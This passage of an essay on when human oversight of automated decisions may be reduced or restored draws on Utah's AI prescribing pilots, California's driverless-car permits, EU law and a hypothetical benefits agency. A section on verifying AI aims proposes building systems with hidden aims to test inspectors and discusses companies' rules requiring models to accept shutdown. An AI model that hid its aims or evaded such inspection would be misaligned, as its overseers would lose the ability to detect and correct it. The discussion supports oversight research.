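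Public Citizen, a consumer group, raised the same concern in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026), objecting that human review in several pilots becomes "episodic rather than continuous". A random 10 percent sample, if it is large, is enough to measure an error rate, but it offers individual patients little protection, since nine in ten get no review unless something goes wrong. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm a missed mistake does, so it makes sense to start with low-risk treatments such as acne cream.

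### Driverless cars in California

California also removes the human from a car in stages. Its Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and public deployment. The Public Utilities Commission must also approve companies that want to carry paying passengers. A safety driver resembles a caseworker who can stop each decision, while the remote staff who monitor a driverless car are more like supervisors at a dashboard.

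A clean record is especially weak evidence about rare harms. About 1.2 people die on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. By the 3/*n* rule, a fleet would have to drive about 250 million miles on unchanged software without a death to show that it was no worse. Regulators can't wait that long before allowing the first driverless test, so they have to rely on minor crashes, simulations and the company's own safety case. Minor crashes are much more common, but a car that avoids them won't necessarily avoid rare fatal mistakes.

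European law has no equivalent stages. Neither the AI Act nor the GDPR specifies a test result that would end human oversight, though both allow a political decision to end it. Under Article 7 of the AI Act, the European Commission can take a use off the high-risk list if the use no longer poses a significant risk and removing it wouldn't lower the overall level of protection. The duty of oversight would then end for that use.

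The GDPR's exception for decisions authorised by law doesn't depend on accuracy either. If no such law applied, a benefits agency would generally have to keep a person involved however good its software was. If one did, the agency might be able to do without that person even with mediocre software.

### Verified aims

The agency could dismiss the inspectors who look for misalignment only if people had a reliable way to verify what a system is trying to do. Halving the error rate brings the agency no closer to that point. METR judged the risk from Anthropic's models to be low, but that judgment can't serve as a condition for ending oversight because it rested mainly on the models' limited capabilities.

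A verification method would itself need a track record. One team could build systems with hidden aims and ask inspectors who don't know the aims to find them. If the inspectors succeeded with all 30 systems, their true miss rate could still be as high as about one in ten under the 3/*n* rule. The result would also apply only to the kinds of aim that the first team had thought to hide.

Under Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Claude should generally put safety first when aims conflict, which means not undermining appropriate human oversight during the current period of AI development. The stated reason is that current models may have mistaken beliefs or flawed values. If people could verify a model's values, much of that reason would disappear.

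This is close to a sunset condition, but "the current period" has no end date, and the constitution sets no test that a model could pass to end it. Anthropic would also be judging its own product. A firmer version would specify the evidence required and let someone outside the company decide whether it was sufficient.

Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, from September 2026, ranks human control above a model's capability, autonomy and task completion. It requires models to accept shutdown and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. As reported, the draft sets no phase, date or finding that would end this ranking. Microsoft plans to revise the draft before using it to guide development from 2027, so it could still add an end condition.

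Whether the code needs an end depends on why Microsoft wants people in control. If it's because models are unreliable, the company should say how reliable they would have to become. If it's because people ought to govern themselves, a permanent rule makes sense, since no test result would justify ending it. If the code rests on both reasons, the company could one day relax the safety checks but keep the limits on who may decide.

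### Someone to answer and pay

The caseworker no longer needs to sign once someone else can answer for the software and pay for its mistakes. Utah tries to arrange this from the start. Every prescription in its AI prescribing pilots is issued under a named physician's licence, companies must carry insurance that covers the AI or set aside their own funds, and patients keep their right to sue. Doctronic's malpractice policy holds the AI to the same level of responsibility as a doctor, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Utah becomes first state to allow AI prescription refills* (2026).

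Insurance can cover compensation, but it cannot take over all of the accountability. Once physicians check only a sample, many prescriptions will be issued under the licence of a physician who has never seen them. She can fairly be held accountable for them if she helped set the AI's rules, sees its results and can stop it. If the company only uses her name, she will be blamed for errors she had little control over, and a lower error rate will only make this happen less often.

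The benefits agency's head of claims could likewise hand her role to another person or organisation with the necessary power and information, but an improvement in the software would not be enough reason to abolish the role.

### A decision that voters can reverse

Where the reason for oversight is legitimacy, it should be reduced or ended only after people whom voters can remove have publicly authorised the software to decide. Parliament may give that authorisation because the software's error rate is low, but a low error rate isn't enough on its own. The authorisation should also be revocable, so that later voters can change their minds.

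Utah's pilots usefully put a time limit on reduced oversight. If officials do nothing, the permission expires and human review returns under the ordinary rules requiring a licensed professional. An agreement lasts at most 12 months, and the state may grant no more than two 12-month extensions. The state's AI office can end a pilot at any time and reports to the legislature every year. Only the legislature or the responsible agency can change the rules permanently.

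Parliament could treat the benefits agency the same way by authorising automated decisions for three years at a time. This would apply Laux's principle of periodical mandates to the software as well as to its overseers. Legitimacy would then no longer be a reason to have a caseworker make each decision, but ministers would still have to approve the rules and thresholds.

Parliament's vote to revoke the authorisation is worth little if the agency can't act on it. If the agency has no caseworkers left and only the vendor knows how the software applies the rules, switching the software off would stop people's benefits.

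### Does better AI make skill more important?

Bainbridge's argument suggests that people need more skill as machines improve, and it is right that the job gets harder. If the software's error rate falls from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, a reviewer's break-even ratio rises from 99 to 199, and she sees half as many mistakes to learn from.

But harder work isn't always more valuable. The agency needs fewer reviewers as the software improves, and if outages become rarer too, it will need its reserve caseworkers less often, so it could reasonably let its staff lose some of their skill.

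As AI improves and agencies depend on it more, they have less reason to train people to cover brief, isolated failures, but more reason to keep enough trained people to run the service without it. If every agency in the country relies on the same AI model, an outage stops all of them at once and none can lend staff to another. If staff lose the skill to do the work themselves, the decision to automate also becomes harder to reverse, just as the AI is making more of the decisions.

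The agency could end its practice scheme if it had a secure fallback. With 250 working days a year, about 400 claims arrive each day. Deciding them from scratch would take 200 hours, or a little under seven hours each for 30 trained people. A second software system could replace many of those people, but only if it didn't share the first one's model, data or supplier. Either way, the agency should test the fallback by switching off the main system for a day each year and checking whether claimants still get correct decisions on time.

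The need for a skill can also disappear. If parliament replaced the benefit with an equal payment to every adult, nobody at the agency would need to know what counts as income.

### Bringing oversight back

When an agency sets a condition for reducing or ending oversight, it should also decide, before anything goes wrong, what would restore it. In Utah, a company whose AI prescribes by itself must report a severe adverse event, data breach or critical failure within 24 hours. The AI must then stop prescribing by itself, and physicians go back to reviewing every case.

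Single events are good triggers for obvious disasters but poor ones for a gradual decline. The benefits agency could restore universal review if the auditor finds three mistakes in her 20 files for the week. That would catch a jump in the error rate to 30 percent almost at once, with a false alarm about once in 20 years. But if the error rate rose gradually to 5 percent, the weekly rule would take about three months on average to be triggered. She could add a quarterly rule, triggered by eight mistakes in 260 files, which would detect a steady 5 percent error rate about 95 percent of the time.

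Triggers also depend on honest reporting. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The car struck her, stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her along the road. About three weeks later, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing, but still allowed it to test with safety drivers. The DMV said it had learned of the dragging from another government agency, and that Cruise hadn't shown it the footage. A company that reports a serious failure may lose its permission to operate, so regulators need their own access to the records.

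Restoring full review also requires enough physicians. Suppose a company's AI issues 5,000 prescriptions a month and a physician needs five minutes to review one. Reviewing 10 percent of them takes about 42 hours a month, and reviewing all of them takes more than 400. If the company employs only enough physicians for the sample, returning to full review would make patients wait or physicians rush. The state could require each company to show in advance that it can call on enough physicians, just as it already requires each to carry insurance.

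The benefits agency would need about 320 hours a week to recheck every claim. The 30 people on its practice rota could cover this by working just under 11 hours a week each, if their managers released them from other work. They might be out of practice, but even weak reviewers can help in a crisis. If the software is getting 30 percent of claims wrong, a caseworker who catches a fifth of its mistakes and wrongly changes 2 percent of its correct decisions still removes a net 46 mistakes per 1,000 claims, compared with 136 for one who catches half.

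If the agency has dismissed everyone who could decide a claim, it must recruit and train replacements while the failure continues, and it may have nobody left to teach them. So it should cut its reserve of trained people more slowly than the hours they spend reviewing, and only after a drill shows that the smaller group can still do the work.
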